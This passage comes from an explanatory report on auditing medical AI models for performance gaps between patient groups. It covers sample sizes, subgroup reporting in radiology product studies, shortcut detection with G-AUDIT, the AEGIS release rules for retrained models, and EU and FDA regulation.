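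| TPR in A and B | Truly sick people per group | People per group at 20% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 1,450 | 14,500 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 5,450 | 54,500 |
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 6,500 | 32,500 | 325,000 |

If B makes up a tenth of the patients and the hospital audits a random sample of everyone, the extra people in A help a little, but the hospital still needs about 32,000 patients to detect the five-point gap. A hospital that repeated this test on fresh data every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the TPRs were equal throughout.

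Published tests of commercial products rarely provide nearly enough information for such an audit. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the make-up of their patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 also reported the product's performance for those groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. In Japan, none of the approved radiology products covered by *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

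An overall figure says little about a small group. If a product finds 84% of all sick patients and women are 47% of them, its TPR for women could be as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-0.84}{0.47} = 66\%,$$

which would happen if every missed patient were a woman. For a group that makes up 14% of the sick patients, it could be zero.

Walston and colleagues also checked 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software. They estimated that each needed at least 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, and that 14 of the datasets were probably too small. This standard is lenient, because 139 patients are only roughly enough to measure one TPR of 90% to within five percentage points. Detecting a difference between 90% in one sex and 85% in the other would take about 680 patients of each sex.

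### Searching the training data for shortcuts

Some problems can be found before the model is used. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which looks for attributes that a model could use as shortcuts, like the portable scanner in the earlier example. G-AUDIT gives each attribute $A$ two scores.

- **Utility** measures how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$. It is the mutual information, $H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$, the drop in uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known.
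- **Detectability** measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image, text or record itself.

An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. If one clinic treated most of the cancers but its photographs looked like those from other clinics, a model could not use the link between clinic and cancer. Where the disease affects how the image looks, Drenkow and colleagues train separate detectors on sick and healthy patients, because a single detector could guess the clinic by recognising the cancer.

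They applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.87 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original size. The size and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three strongest candidates.

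To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark to the images, linked to the label about as strongly as these attributes are. They trained a model on the marked images, and its AUC fell by about 0.2 when they tested it on images with the link reversed. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the link was completely reversed.

G-AUDIT cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real medical sign, so experts have to judge each attribute it flags. It also measures utility against the recorded labels, so if doctors in one clinic miss more cancers, the clinic will appear to predict the disease even if cancer is just as common among its patients.

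### Rules for releasing an updated model

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) sets rules for deciding whether to release the new one. It tests each new version on a fixed set of patients and checks the following conditions in order. The thresholds come from a trial on predicting sepsis, and the researchers call them illustrative.

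1. **Reject** if the TPR is below 0.65.
2. **Send to clinical review** if the TPR is below 0.66, the FPR is above 0.40, or the TPR is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
3. **Approve with conditions** if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70. This score is, in effect, the share of 34 features whose distribution has changed significantly.
4. **Approve** otherwise.

A separate alarm concerns the model already in use. It can sound whatever happens to the new one.

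| Round | New data | TPR | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Same hospital | 0.742 to 0.753 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Another hospital | 0.809 | 0.41 | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Clean, but with the other hospital's records still in the training set | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approve |
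| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and features | 0.428 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger particular results, so the table shows that the rules work as written. Oddly, the model in round 8 was approved even though its TPR was lower than that of the model sent to review in round 7. This happened because the alarm suspends the comparison with the first version, on the reasoning that a replacement is more urgent when the model in use is failing.

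A more realistic test compared patients from two hospitals. The drift score crossed 0.30 in every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, in 11% of batches of 200 and in no batches of 100. There were no false alarms, but a small clinic might take a long time to see enough patients to trigger a warning.

The true positive rate differed by up to 12 points between age groups or between the sexes. Afdideh and colleagues describe these fairness gaps as small, and no decision changed because of them. They assume that the labels are correct, and their drift score does not detect concept shift.

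A fixed test set can become outdated. In a second trial, on outlining brain tumours, the round 11 model scored 0.931 on the newest scans, its best result on incoming data. AEGIS rejected it because it scored 0.707 on the fixed set, below the 0.742 of the last released version. Such a check protects patients like those in the old data, but it could block a model that has correctly adapted to a changed population.

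### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, listed as in force on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs, as in the policing example. Neither article sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

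These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late:

- to 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices

A system already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. For products such as medical devices, the European Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Articles 10 and 15, where the product's own safety law gives equal protection.

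The regulation also makes it easier to obtain group records. Under a new Article 4a, developers and users of AI systems may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An organisation that audits its model every year may therefore have to collect the same data again for each audit.

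In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices file a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, such as retraining on new data, and how they will carry out and monitor them. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no new approval. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the maker should specify in advance the performance measures and patient subgroups it will use for monitoring. The FDA's guidance on these plans, issued in August 2025, is not binding. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the guidance nor the EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version.

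Outside such plans, a model's gradual loss of accuracy can go unrecorded, because the FDA's adverse event database only collects reports of individual incidents.
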